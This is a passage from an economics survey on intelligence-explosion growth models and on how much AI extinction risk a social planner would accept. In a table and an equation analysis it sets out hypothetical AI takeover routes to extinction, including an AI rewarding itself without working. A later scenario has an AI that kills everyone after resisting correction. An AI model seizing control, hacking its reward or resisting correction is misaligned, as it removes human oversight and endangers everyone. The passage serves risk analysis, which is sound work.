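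The simple model treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers also have to test ideas by training models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that limits on data, or on computing power for these experiments, may slow software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent.

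A small change to the equation shows how much this could matter. Let research effort combine thinking, C·A, with experimental computing power E:

R = (C·A)^(1−e)·E^e

where e is the weight of experiments. If E is fixed, the exponent of A in the growth rate falls from λ−β to (1−e)·λ−β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, growth explodes when experiments carry no weight. When they carry half the weight, the exponent is −0.1 and growth fades. The condition for an explosion is now that λ/β exceeds 2. Better algorithms could soften this result by making each experiment cheaper. It would be harsher if thinking and experiments substitute poorly for each other, because experiments would then limit research more and more as thinking became cheap. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to measure this elasticity from changes in relative prices was inconclusive.

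Algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T is fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, and capability then stays at T². Past progress does seem to have favoured large models, possibly because companies were building large models and looked for algorithms that suited them. If so, research under fixed computing power might find other kinds of improvement.

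People can limit research too, for as long as AI cannot do all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency increases the number of AI researchers, and capability increases the share of research tasks they can do. If AI can do a share f of the tasks and L people do the rest, even unlimited computing power cannot raise research effort above

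L·(1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ, below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ = 0.5 and f = 0.9, the ceiling is 100 times what the people could do alone. At f = 0.99 it is 10,000 times. More efficient AI brings research closer to the ceiling but cannot lift it, while more capable AI lifts the ceiling but may leave too few AI researchers to reach it. An explosion that lasts requires returns above 1 on both kinds of progress. The estimates in the table concern efficiency, so even a reliable λ/β would settle only half of the condition.

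Uneven progress could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which could look like the start of an explosion while it lasted. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would double and then stop rising.

### How long each round takes

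In growth models that use differential equations, each improvement feeds into further research at once. In practice, a new AI system must be designed, trained and tested before it can contribute, and Ord shows that this delay changes the mathematics. He calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time.

In Solomonoff's model, the simplest example, computers do the research that makes computers faster. If one doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so speed becomes infinite. But if every round of improvement takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A remains finite at every date, however large the improvements are. Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if the rounds take a finite total time and A grows without limit over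 them. The improvements can shrink from one round to the next, provided they do not shrink too quickly.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Building a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades, and developing a better pretraining method can take months. Software that directs a fixed AI model can change in seconds, but he expects the gains from changing it alone to run out. He finds it plausible that growth would instead accelerate while AI takes over from people and rounds get shorter, settle at a high exponential rate once rounds can get no shorter, and finally level off at some limit of chips, data or algorithms. In the exponential phase, if each monthly round improved A by 10 per cent, for example, A would roughly triple every year.

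Such a path has no finite-time singularity, but it could still lead to a technological singularity in Growiec's sense.

### Spillovers between software, hardware and the economy

AI could improve technologies other than software. In Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, larger training runs automate tasks, including those that improve software and chips, and these gains help make even larger runs possible.

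Davidson and colleagues generalise the idea to a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector raises productivity in others. Suppose there are two sectors, software and hardware, and a 1 per cent improvement in either raises that sector's yearly research output by 0.8 per cent. Growth in each sector would fade on its own, since 0.8 is below 1. If the same improvement also raises research output in the other sector by 0.3 per cent, improving both by 1 per cent raises the research output of each by 1.1 per cent, which is above 1, so growth in both becomes explosive.

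The wider economy adds another loop, because higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can sustain acceleration even without better algorithms, if more capable AI earns enough to buy more computing power and data, which make it more capable again. The loop already operates within individual AI companies. It is probably slower for the economy as a whole, and its strength depends on five further elasticities. Studies of how AI models improve with scale give a figure for one of them, which measures how capability responds to the computing power used in training. But there is little direct evidence on how much the economy's output rises as AI becomes more capable.

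In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth accelerates slowly for at least 75 years. Jones and Tonetti extended the historical pace of automation, while Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated. Davidson and colleagues add that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, so the forecasts differ more because of the pace of automation than because of the theory of research.

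Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The order is plausible because past returns to chip research were high, and building more chip factories does not depend on new ideas the way research does. But the two chip loops also involve factories and physical construction, so an explosion that relied on them would probably take longer than one in software. The odds are judgements based on qualitative arguments.

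### Is there a threshold?

The models have a sharp threshold, at λ = β in the simplest case and at a combined feedback strength of 1 in the network. Long-run growth is entirely different on the two sides, but little changes at the moment of crossing. If gradual automation raises the feedback strength from 0.9 to 1.1, growth stops slowing down and begins to speed up from whatever rate it had reached. In the table, the three paths differ by only about a quarter after two years.

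Observers could therefore cross the border without knowing it. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a coming singularity, because the outcome depends on returns at levels of technology that nobody has reached. If A grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on, A would still be finite at every date.

Kendiukhov assumes an abrupt change in the model on the day AI replaces the human engineer, but allows that acceleration may begin earlier, while people and AI work together. The filter claim depends on some such abrupt change. Research feedback can produce one if the last steps of automation come quickly, but if they come slowly, the same equations describe a long acceleration with no obvious beginning.

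### From software to output

An explosion in software progress may not cause an explosion in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to continue. AI could become extremely good at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and improve much more slowly at tasks for which training data are scarce. Ord makes a similar point about efficiency. Even with unlimited computing power, present kinds of AI might not learn to do work whose quality is hard to score. Narrow progress could still lead to broader progress, for instance by producing AI that learns new tasks from very few examples.

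If it does spread, and software becomes unlimited for every kind of work, physical production will still need hardware. In the hardware–software model of the previous section, if hardware earns half of all income today, unlimited software multiplies the output of a fixed stock of hardware by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. This limit is twofold at σ = 0.5, fourfold at σ = 2/3 and about thirtyfold at σ = 0.83, the value that Growiec and colleagues chose for the United States.

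A fourfold gain is roughly how much the output–capital ratio would have to rise for output to grow by 25 per cent a year. So if σ is above about two-thirds, and machines can also do the physical work, a software explosion could be enough to start explosive growth in output. Below that value, output would rise once, and further growth would depend on how fast the economy could build hardware. The half share is an assumption, and nobody has observed σ when software is thousands of times more abundant than today. The calculation also leaves out energy and raw materials.

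A civilisation could face the risk of extinction in Growiec's argument while its output was still growing at an ordinary rate. Ord notes that AI research running at ten times its present speed would fit a decade of progress into each year, even if the shape of the curve of progress never changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect sudden gains in capability to leave less time to put safeguards in place.

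## Models that add a risk of extinction to growth

Standard growth models take for granted that people will be alive to enjoy the output. To drop that assumption, economists weight the welfare of each future year by the survival probability M(t):

welfare = ∫ e^(−ρt)·u(C(t))·M(t) dt, with the integral running from 0 to infinity

Here C is consumption, u(C) is the utility (well-being) it provides, and the discount rate ρ is the yearly rate at which future welfare receives less weight. The models imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who maximises the welfare of everyone. The usual utility function is

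u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

The utility function gives death a utility of zero and measures consumption, C, in multiples of the level at which life is only just worth living. The parameter θ, relative risk aversion, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When θ is above 1, utility has an upper limit of 1/(θ−1). With θ = 2, utility is 0.9 at C = 10 and 0.99 at C = 100, and it never reaches 1. At θ = 1, the formula becomes log(C), which has no upper limit. A rich planner with θ above 1 would therefore gain little utility from further growth but lose nearly the maximum possible utility through extinction.

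### A risk in every discovery

Charles Jones's "Life and Growth" (2016) contains what he calls a Russian roulette model. New technology makes people richer, but each advance carries some chance of killing everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write its hazard rate as

m = κ × (growth rate of technology)

where κ is a constant. If κ is 0.01, each doubling of technology carries an extinction risk of about 0.7 per cent. Ten doublings carry a risk of 6.7 per cent, whether they take 350 years at 2 per cent growth or 35 years at 20 per cent.

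The planner can avoid further risk by halting progress. One more per cent of growth adds 1 per cent of C^(1−θ) to utility in every later year, and it exposes all later utility to a risk of κ per cent. Progress should therefore stop when

C^(1−θ) = κ·u(C)

With θ = 2 and κ = 0.01, this happens at C = 101. Growing from C = 1 to that level carries a total risk of about 4.5 per cent. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, a planner with θ above 1 always stops at some finite level of technology. Survivors then live in a rich economy that no longer grows, an outcome the filter claim excludes. Stopping is perfectly safe here only because the model assumes that existing technology poses no danger.

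### Consumption against safety

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier paper with the same title, made risk depend on what the economy produces:

m = k·C^ε·H^(−η)

C is now total consumption, and H is the total amount of safety goods, such as pollution control, laboratory protection and more reliable locks on nuclear weapons. One per cent more consumption raises the hazard by ε per cent, and one per cent more safety goods lowers it by η per cent. Aschenbrenner uses totals rather than amounts per head because climate change, for instance, depends on the world's total emissions.

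Suppose first that society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety. C and H then grow at the same rate, and the hazard grows at ε−η times that rate. If η is larger than ε, growth by itself lowers the hazard. If ε exceeds η by 0.5 and total output grows by 3 per cent a year, the hazard rises by 1.5 per cent a year and doubles every 46 years.

As people grow richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable compared with staying alive, so a planner would move workers and scientists into safety rather than keep the share fixed. If ε exceeds η by a moderate amount, the hazard first rises and later falls. Economists call this inverted U the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a proposed pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. Aschenbrenner stresses in *Securing posterity*, an essay for general readers in Works in Progress, that the hazard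 eventually falls even if society is impatient. But if ε is much larger than η and research has steeply diminishing returns, no allocation of resources prevents an eventual catastrophe.

### Deriving the inverted U

The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner makes the turning point easier to derive. Technology A grows at a constant rate g and sets the highest feasible consumption. Society consumes a fraction x of that and gives up the rest for safety, so C = A·x. The hazard is

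m = k·A^p·x^q, with q > p > 0 and q > 1

Because p is positive, new technology is dangerous unless policy responds. Because q exceeds p, a society could lower the hazard by keeping its consumption constant and spending every gain on safety. Safety spending has diminishing returns because q exceeds 1.

Now let the planner consider consuming 1 per cent more. This adds 1 per cent of C^(1−θ) to current utility. It also raises the hazard by q per cent, which costs 1 per cent of q·m·v, where v is the expected discounted value of the future. While people are poor, the gain is larger even without any safety spending. The planner leaves x at 1, and the hazard rises at the rate p·g. Later the two sides balance, and

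m = C^(1−θ)/(q·v)

What happens next depends on θ:

- With θ above 1, v approaches a ceiling while C^(1−θ) keeps shrinking. The hazard falls exponentially and adds up to a finite total, so humankind has some chance of surviving for ever.
- With θ equal to 1, v grows along a straight line and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t has no limit, so extinction is certain eventually.
- With θ below 1, v grows as fast as C^(1−θ). The hazard settles at a constant level, and extinction is again certain.

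Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case θ = 1.5, p = 1 and q = 2, with g and ρ at 2 per cent. The hazard starts at about 0.1 per cent a year today, peaks about 25 years from now at a little under 0.2 per cent, and eventually falls by 0.4 per cent of its value each year. The chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. The simulation is an illustration, not a forecast. They took today's hazard from a figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics and chose p and q partly to make the curve easy to see.

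The simulated survivors give up much of their potential consumption. In the long run, x falls by 1.2 per cent a year, and consumption grows by 0.8 per cent instead of the feasible 2 per cent. After two centuries at those rates, people would consume about 9 per cent of what they could, though still five times as much as at the start. If AI raised feasible growth to 25 per cent a year, the same parameters would give consumption growth of 10 per cent. People in this model survive by giving up part of the acceleration, whereas under the filter claim, survivors would enjoy all of it.

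### Why faster growth can lower total risk

State risk is the risk people face each year they spend at a given level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a range of technologies with an extinction hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, and the passage takes 200 years. The hazard adds up to 0.4, so the probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. If the world moves twice as fast, the passage takes 100 years and the probability falls to 18 per cent.

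Permanent stagnation is the worst policy in this setting because it holds the hazard constant, which makes extinction eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly hazard might fall, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

Their argument also covers the case in which advanced technology never becomes safe enough. Extinction is then certain at any speed, so acceleration cannot reduce the chance of surviving for ever. If technology does become safe enough, acceleration makes that happen sooner. In the December version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that development can lower risk by speeding up technological solutions and by making a planner more willing to spend on safety. They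 conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

The benefit can be small, however. In the simulation, a leap ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years with a hazard near 0.1 per cent. Faster growth also brings the peak in risk forward, so people alive now may face more danger even though total risk falls.

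The conclusion also requires safety measures to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protection improves on its own timetable. The hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and is proportional to A/(1+t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows like (1+t)^0.5, the hazard adds up to 0.02 and humankind has a 98 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If A grows faster, like (1+t)^1.5, protection does not speed up to match, so the total hazard is infinite and extinction is certain.

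### Transition risk and the filter

Transition risk is risk that people run once, when they introduce a new technology. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between transition risk and ongoing risk to AI. Operating a model of a given ability creates a hazard every month, while training a stronger one creates a hazard for each gain in ability. Slower development spreads the same gains over more months, so it increases the total risk from operating models but not the total risk from training them.

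Whether speed changes the total hazard depends on how strongly the pace of development affects the yearly hazard. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to (dA/dt)^z, where a larger z means a stronger effect. Doubling the pace then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^z but halves the length of the passage, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(z−1). The table applies this to a passage with a total hazard of 0.4 at normal speed.

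| z | Total hazard at double speed | Extinction at normal speed | Extinction at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk) | 0.2 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 33% | 25% |
| 1 (Russian roulette) | 0.4 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 33% | 55% |

Values of z above 1 are plausible if developers release several untested systems at once and the systems interact, or if each safety test needs a fixed number of months. Developers would then take more steps without adequate tests when progress is rapid.

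The ten-year filter in the first section carried a 63 per cent chance of extinction. If each year in the filter added to the risk, passing through at double speed would reduce that chance to 39 per cent. Growiec's argument that people get only one try at alignment suggests a one-off risk instead. In that case, doubling the speed leaves the chance at 63 per cent when z is 1 and raises it to 86 per cent when z is 2.

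Both kinds of risk can exist together. Suppose that, at today's speed, a passage carries a total state hazard of 0.1 and a total transition hazard of 0.4 with z = 2. At s times today's speed, the sum is

0.1/s + 0.4·s

The chance of extinction is lowest at half of today's speed, where it is 33 per cent, compared with 39 per cent at today's speed. At a tenth of today's speed it is 65 per cent, because the state risk lasts so long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the same trade-off in the December 2025 paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). They conclude that the safest growth rate may be finite but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

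A positive rate can still be very low. If the state hazard in the example were 0.004 instead of 0.1, the safest speed would be a tenth of today's, and slowing to it would cut the chance of extinction from 33 to 8 per cent. Someone who thinks the present world is fairly safe and the arrival of TAI very dangerous can therefore accept the model and still want AI development to slow sharply.

Policy changes these thresholds. In the 2024 model, once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk if z is below 1 + q/(θ−1). With q = 2 and θ = 1.5, this limit is 5 instead of 1, because faster progress leads the planner to take stricter precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the formula favours speed because it assumes that one precaution protects against all simultaneous experiments. Monitoring waste water for new diseases might do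 this, but safety equipment that every laboratory must buy does not.

### Five ways a takeover could lead to extinction

In the models so far, the hazard is a number that rises or falls with technology, consumption and policy. Growiec and Prettner describe what might cause that hazard after an AI takeover. They distinguish five failure modes, most of which change either the AI's goal or the hazard in the welfare formula. The table shows what each set of equations assumes and what follows from it.

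| Failure | Example | What follows | What the model assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gives people no weight | It turns all materials into paperclips | Human consumption falls to zero | The AI controls all resources from the day of the takeover |
| Its goal omits something vital | Fresh water or oxygen | The AI supplies as little of it as possible | The AI's other goals do not require living people |
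| Its goal includes something lethal | Bacteria that help to produce energy but kill people | The AI produces it | The product is deadly and people cannot avoid it |
| Side effects of growth build up | Pollution, or loss of purpose in an automated world | Extinction is certain eventually | The hazard rises with consumption and nobody reduces it |
| The AI stops working | It finds a way to reward itself without doing its work | Nothing definite | People can no longer run the machines themselves |

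Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that whether a shutdown threatens human survival depends on the state of the world at the time. In the other cases, extinction might not be immediate. An AI whose goal omits oxygen might supply it for decades because it cannot yet separate oxygen from the things it does value. People would survive until the AI learned how to separate them.

### From a missing term to extinction

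In the case of the vital omission, the AI values most of what people value. Human consumption has two parts, C1 and C2, but the AI's goal includes only C1. Resources spent on C2 leave less for C1 and investment and don't advance the goal. The AI therefore sets C2 to its minimum, which is usually zero, and people die if they need C2 to live.

The argument is valid for the goal as written, but only because that goal omits C2 entirely. Suppose the AI instead maximises log(C1) + w·log(C2), where w is a small weight. It then spends a share w/(1+w) of its consumption budget on C2, which is about 1 per cent if w is 0.01. That might be fatal in the first year, when the budget is still small. But after about 21 years of growth at 25 per cent a year, the economy would be a hundred times larger, and 1 per cent of the budget would roughly equal all of today's consumption. With the utility function for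 θ = 2 instead of the logarithm, the share would be 9 per cent.

This result comes from curved utility, which makes the first units of any good very valuable. An AI with a linear goal would spend its whole budget on whichever good had the higher weight, so a small error in the weights could be as deadly as leaving a good out of the goal. Whether a flawed goal leads to extinction therefore depends on the goal's shape as well as its contents, and growth theory does not predict which shapes AI training produces.

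The derivation also assumes that C1 counts even if nobody is alive to consume it. If the goal refers to goods that living people enjoy, their death would reduce C1 to zero. The AI would then have a reason to keep people alive, perhaps at bare subsistence. Growiec and Prettner would count this terrible future as doom, but humankind would not be extinct.

They reply to such doubts with Goodhart's Law, which holds that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Because people do not know their own values exactly and pursue stand-ins such as income per head, they can specify a goal wrongly in many ways and correctly in only one, which makes some error likely. Concluding that an error would lead to extinction still requires the further assumptions about total omission, shape and control.

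### A hazard that keeps rising

For side effects that build up, Growiec and Prettner include the risk of triggering a war or releasing a bioweapon, damage to human bodies from pollution, and damage to minds from a loss of agency and social ties. An AI that could still correct its goals would notice the danger and spend more on safety, so the hazard would follow a Kuznets curve. An AI with permanently fixed goals might never do so. One of their hazard functions for this case is

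m = ε·log(C)

where ε measures how strongly growth creates danger. If consumption starts at C = 1 and grows at the rate g, then log(C) = g·t and the hazard rises along a straight line, m = ε·g·t. The probability of surviving until time t is e^(−εgt²/2). Adding this up over all future years gives the expected survival time:

√(π/(2εg))

With ε = 0.001 and growth of 25 per cent a year, expected survival is about 79 years. The hazard starts at zero and rises to 1 per cent a year after 40 years and 2 per cent after 80. With growth of 2.5 per cent, expected survival is about 251 years, so growth ten times faster shortens it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If people start out well above subsistence, the hazard starts above zero and expected survival is shorter.

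This hazard is a state risk because it depends on the level of consumption, not on how fast consumption rises. Yet faster growth shortens human survival, the opposite of the result for the 200-year passage, because higher consumption only increases the danger and never leads to safety. The probability of surviving for ever is zero at any rate of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find that, when θ is below 1, acceleration can shorten the expected life of a civilisation that will go extinct anyway.

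Growiec and Prettner also test a milder function in which the hazard levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1 per cent a year and rapid growth, humanity could expect to survive a little over 100 years. Both functions are assumptions, because nobody has the data to estimate ε or the ceiling. The equations show that an unchecked hazard eventually kills everyone, even if it rises slowly, but not that growth under an AI would create one.

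### Objections to the Kuznets curve

The models with a planner have a different problem because no one makes decisions for the whole world. A global planner would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, yet several states keep them. A country that pays for safety bears the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, and fear of falling behind a rival can lead even a very rich country to take risks.

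A defender of the model can answer that it already allows for one large political failure, neglect of future generations, because the curve turns down at any discount rate. But rivalry is a different problem, and greater wealth does not obviously cure it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophe even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

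The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's original hazard function. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the most worrying risks probably come from the growth of technology and not from consumption, so cutting consumption might do little to reduce them. The 2024 model addresses this by making the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands the criticism. However, it still assumes that q exceeds p, so that sacrifices can always outweigh the dangers of new technology. If q were no larger than p, only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent extinction.

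These exponents may not be constant either. Society could shift to safer products without consuming less, or a single discovery could make mass destruction easy. Estimates from past data would then be a poor guide to the technologies that matter most. The claim that wealth makes people willing to spend more on safety is much more secure than the claim that this spending will be enough.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubts that speeding through the dangerous period makes sense if the risk peaks very high, as it might for advanced AI. Suppose that today's risk of extinction is 0.01 per cent a year and that crossing the dangerous period carries a 63 per cent risk. Waiting 1,000 years would raise the total risk to 67 per cent if the crossing stayed equally dangerous. Never crossing would give people an expected 10,000 years before certain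 extinction, while crossing now would give them a 37 per cent chance of an unlimited future. A planner who discounts the future at 2 per cent a year gives almost no weight to anything 1,000 years away and could reasonably refuse to cross.

The same commenter suggests flattening the curve by spending more on safety while growth continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the technologies used to engineer pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than any change in the overall pace of research. Their results do not count against the commenter's suggestion, because this work concerns a balanced acceleration of all technologies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even several years of research effort on goals other than faster science could be valuable.

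## How much extinction risk a planner would accept for faster growth

A planner deciding whether to move the world from a slow, safe growth path to a fast, dangerous one must decide how much extinction risk to accept. For a planner with θ = 2, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the tolerable risk of extinction from AI at about 5 per cent. Growiec and Prettner put it at about 0.001 per cent, mainly because they make a different assumption about the value of being alive.

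### Comparing the two paths

Let W0 be total welfare if the economy grows slowly and AI poses no risk, and let W1 be total welfare if AI makes the economy grow fast and everyone survives. Death has a utility of zero. If AI kills everyone at the start with probability P, expected welfare on the fast path is therefore (1−P)·W1. The planner is indifferent between the paths when

(1−P)·W1 = W0, or P = 1 − W0/W1

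If fast growth raised welfare from 100 to 125, for example, the planner would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent.

The extinction risk a planner would accept therefore depends on how much better a very rich life is than a present one, which θ determines. If people today consume seven times the level at which life is only just worth living, then with θ = 2 their utility is 1 − 1/7, or 86 per cent of the upper limit. Infinite consumption would add only a sixth to that. A planner choosing between infinite consumption and today's level for ever would accept a risk of at most 1 in 7.

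With θ = 1, utility has no upper limit, so fast enough growth can outweigh any risk short of certain extinction.

The planner accepts even more risk when θ is below 1. Growiec and Prettner include the case θ = 0.7, in which utility eventually grows at 0.3 times the growth rate of consumption. If consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, utility grows by 9 per cent a year, while discounting reduces its weight by only 3 per cent a year. Welfare on the fast path is therefore infinite, so the planner would take any gamble that left some chance of survival.

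### Jones's two models

In Jones's first model, the planner decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year adds 10 per cent to consumption in every future year, but brings an expected loss of 1 per cent of v in each. The planner should therefore continue until v reaches 10, when the gain and the loss are equal.

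Jones puts v at 6 for the average American today. With θ = 1, v rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. With θ = 2, v rises much faster and reaches 10 when consumption is 57 per cent higher. That takes four and a half years, over which the total risk is 4 per cent.

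If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of θ. Jones says he made up both hazard rates to illustrate the trade-off.

The risk a person would accept also depends on how much they consume. With θ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5. At a yearly extinction risk of 2 per cent, that person would want to run the AI for about five years, while the average American would not run it at all.

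The second model is closer to the filter claim, because the risk comes once, at the moment of adoption. Growth without AI is 2 per cent a year. The planner discounts future welfare at an effective rate of 2 per cent, which combines pure discounting with births and deaths. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept if AI raised growth to 10 per cent or immediately made consumption infinite, with and without a halved death rate.

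| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones reports these figures in the working paper. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), addresses the same question of when to continue with AI and when to stop.

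When θ is above 1, infinite consumption is worth little more than growth of 10 per cent. Jones derives the tolerated risk for that case, here with g for the growth rate without AI and ρ for the effective discount rate:

P = 1/(1 + (θ−1)·v) × 1/(1 + (θ−1)·g/ρ)

The first factor is the share of the maximum utility that people do not yet have. With θ = 2 and v = 6, it is 1/7. The second factor accounts for slow growth, which would eventually bring people most of that missing utility anyway. With g and ρ both at 2 per cent, it is 1/2. The product is 1/14, or 7.1 per cent.

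At θ = 1 or below, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics favours values above 1. An unappealing implication is a fair reason to doubt a utility function, but it doesn't measure how much people would value extreme wealth.

### If AI also lengthens life

In Jones's model, halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the extinction risk the planner would accept at θ = 2 from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra years of life do not lose value in the way extra consumption does, so the upper bound on utility no longer limits the gain.

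Most of the effect comes from the lower death rate rather than from faster growth. The lower death rate reduces the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent. If utility stayed constant for ever, this would raise total welfare by a third, and the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 per cent, for the longer lives alone.

This result depends on the assumption that only AI can lengthen life. In the model, the death rate without AI stays at 1 per cent for ever, even though the economy keeps growing and medicine would presumably improve. If slower progress also halved the death rate after 50 years, the extinction risk the planner would accept would fall from 25 per cent to about 16 per cent.

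The acceptable risk also depends on how the planner counts people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. He checks this with a second example in which the number of births each year is fixed and the planner does not discount the future. Doubling the length of life then justifies a 50 per cent risk of extinction, but it also doubles the number of people alive. If births fell enough to keep the population the same size, the total number of life-years would not change, and a planner who simply adds them up would gain nothing from longer lives.

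Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, avoids this problem by counting only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If P is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises their life expectancy when (1−P)·1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any P below 97 per cent. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

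The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the length of the extra life and on giving every future year the same weight. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Under the original assumptions, but with future years discounted at 3 per cent, the limit would be about 44 per cent. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Life expectancy also omits much that people alive today care about, including whether their children and their society outlive them.

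### Growiec and Prettner's figures

In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Growiec and Prettner compare annual growth of 1.75 per cent without an AI takeover to faster growth after one. They assume that everyone dies immediately if the AI turns out to be misaligned. With post-takeover growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner would accept a 45 per cent risk of extinction at θ = 1, 0.28 per cent at θ = 1.5 and about 0.001 per cent at θ = 2.

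The text gives the middle figure as "0.0028%" in one place, but the table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent, and the later discussion also uses 0.28 per cent.

When utility has no upper limit, faster growth greatly raises the extinction risk a planner would accept. As growth after the takeover increases from 5 to 40 per cent, the accepted risk rises from 9 to 53 per cent at θ = 1, but stays between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent at θ = 1.5.

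Growiec and Prettner also calculate how soon AI could cause extinction that is certain to happen before the planner would rather do without AI. At θ = 1.5, the threshold is 196 years. Discounting explains why the same planner refuses an immediate extinction risk of 0.3 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, everything after year 196 has a weight of e^(−0.03×196), or 0.28 per cent of the total.

A third calculation combines an immediate extinction risk of 0.003 per cent with a delayed one, in which an AI that begins well aligned kills everyone after 50 years because it resists correction. At θ = 1.5 the planner accepts a delayed risk of up to 1.2 per cent. At θ = 2 the planner accepts no delayed risk, because the fixed immediate risk exceeds the 0.001 per cent the planner would tolerate. When hazards rise with consumption, the planner rejects AI in practice whenever θ is 1.5 or higher.

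### What a year of life is worth

The very low figures depend on how far today's consumption lies above the level at which utility is zero. Growiec and Prettner's formula reproduces their published risks only if today's consumption, their starting point, is about 47,000 times that level. They do not report this number or the recalculated risks that follow, which are derived here from their formulas.

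For someone who consumes 40,000 dollars a year, a multiple of 47,000 means that life would be just worth living on 85 cents a year. The multiple may be this large because consumption was entered in dollars, which made one dollar a year the subsistence level.

The multiple matters because it fixes the value of a year of life. In years of consumption, that value is

v = u(C)/(C·u′(C))

where u′(C) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. This gives log(C) at θ = 1, 2(√C − 1) at θ = 1.5 and C − 1 at θ = 2. With C = 47,000, a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption at θ = 1, about 430 at θ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at θ = 2. For the same consumer, the last figure comes to almost 1.9 billion dollars for each year of life.

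In the next table, growth is still 30 per cent and the discount rate is still 3 per cent, but a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption throughout.

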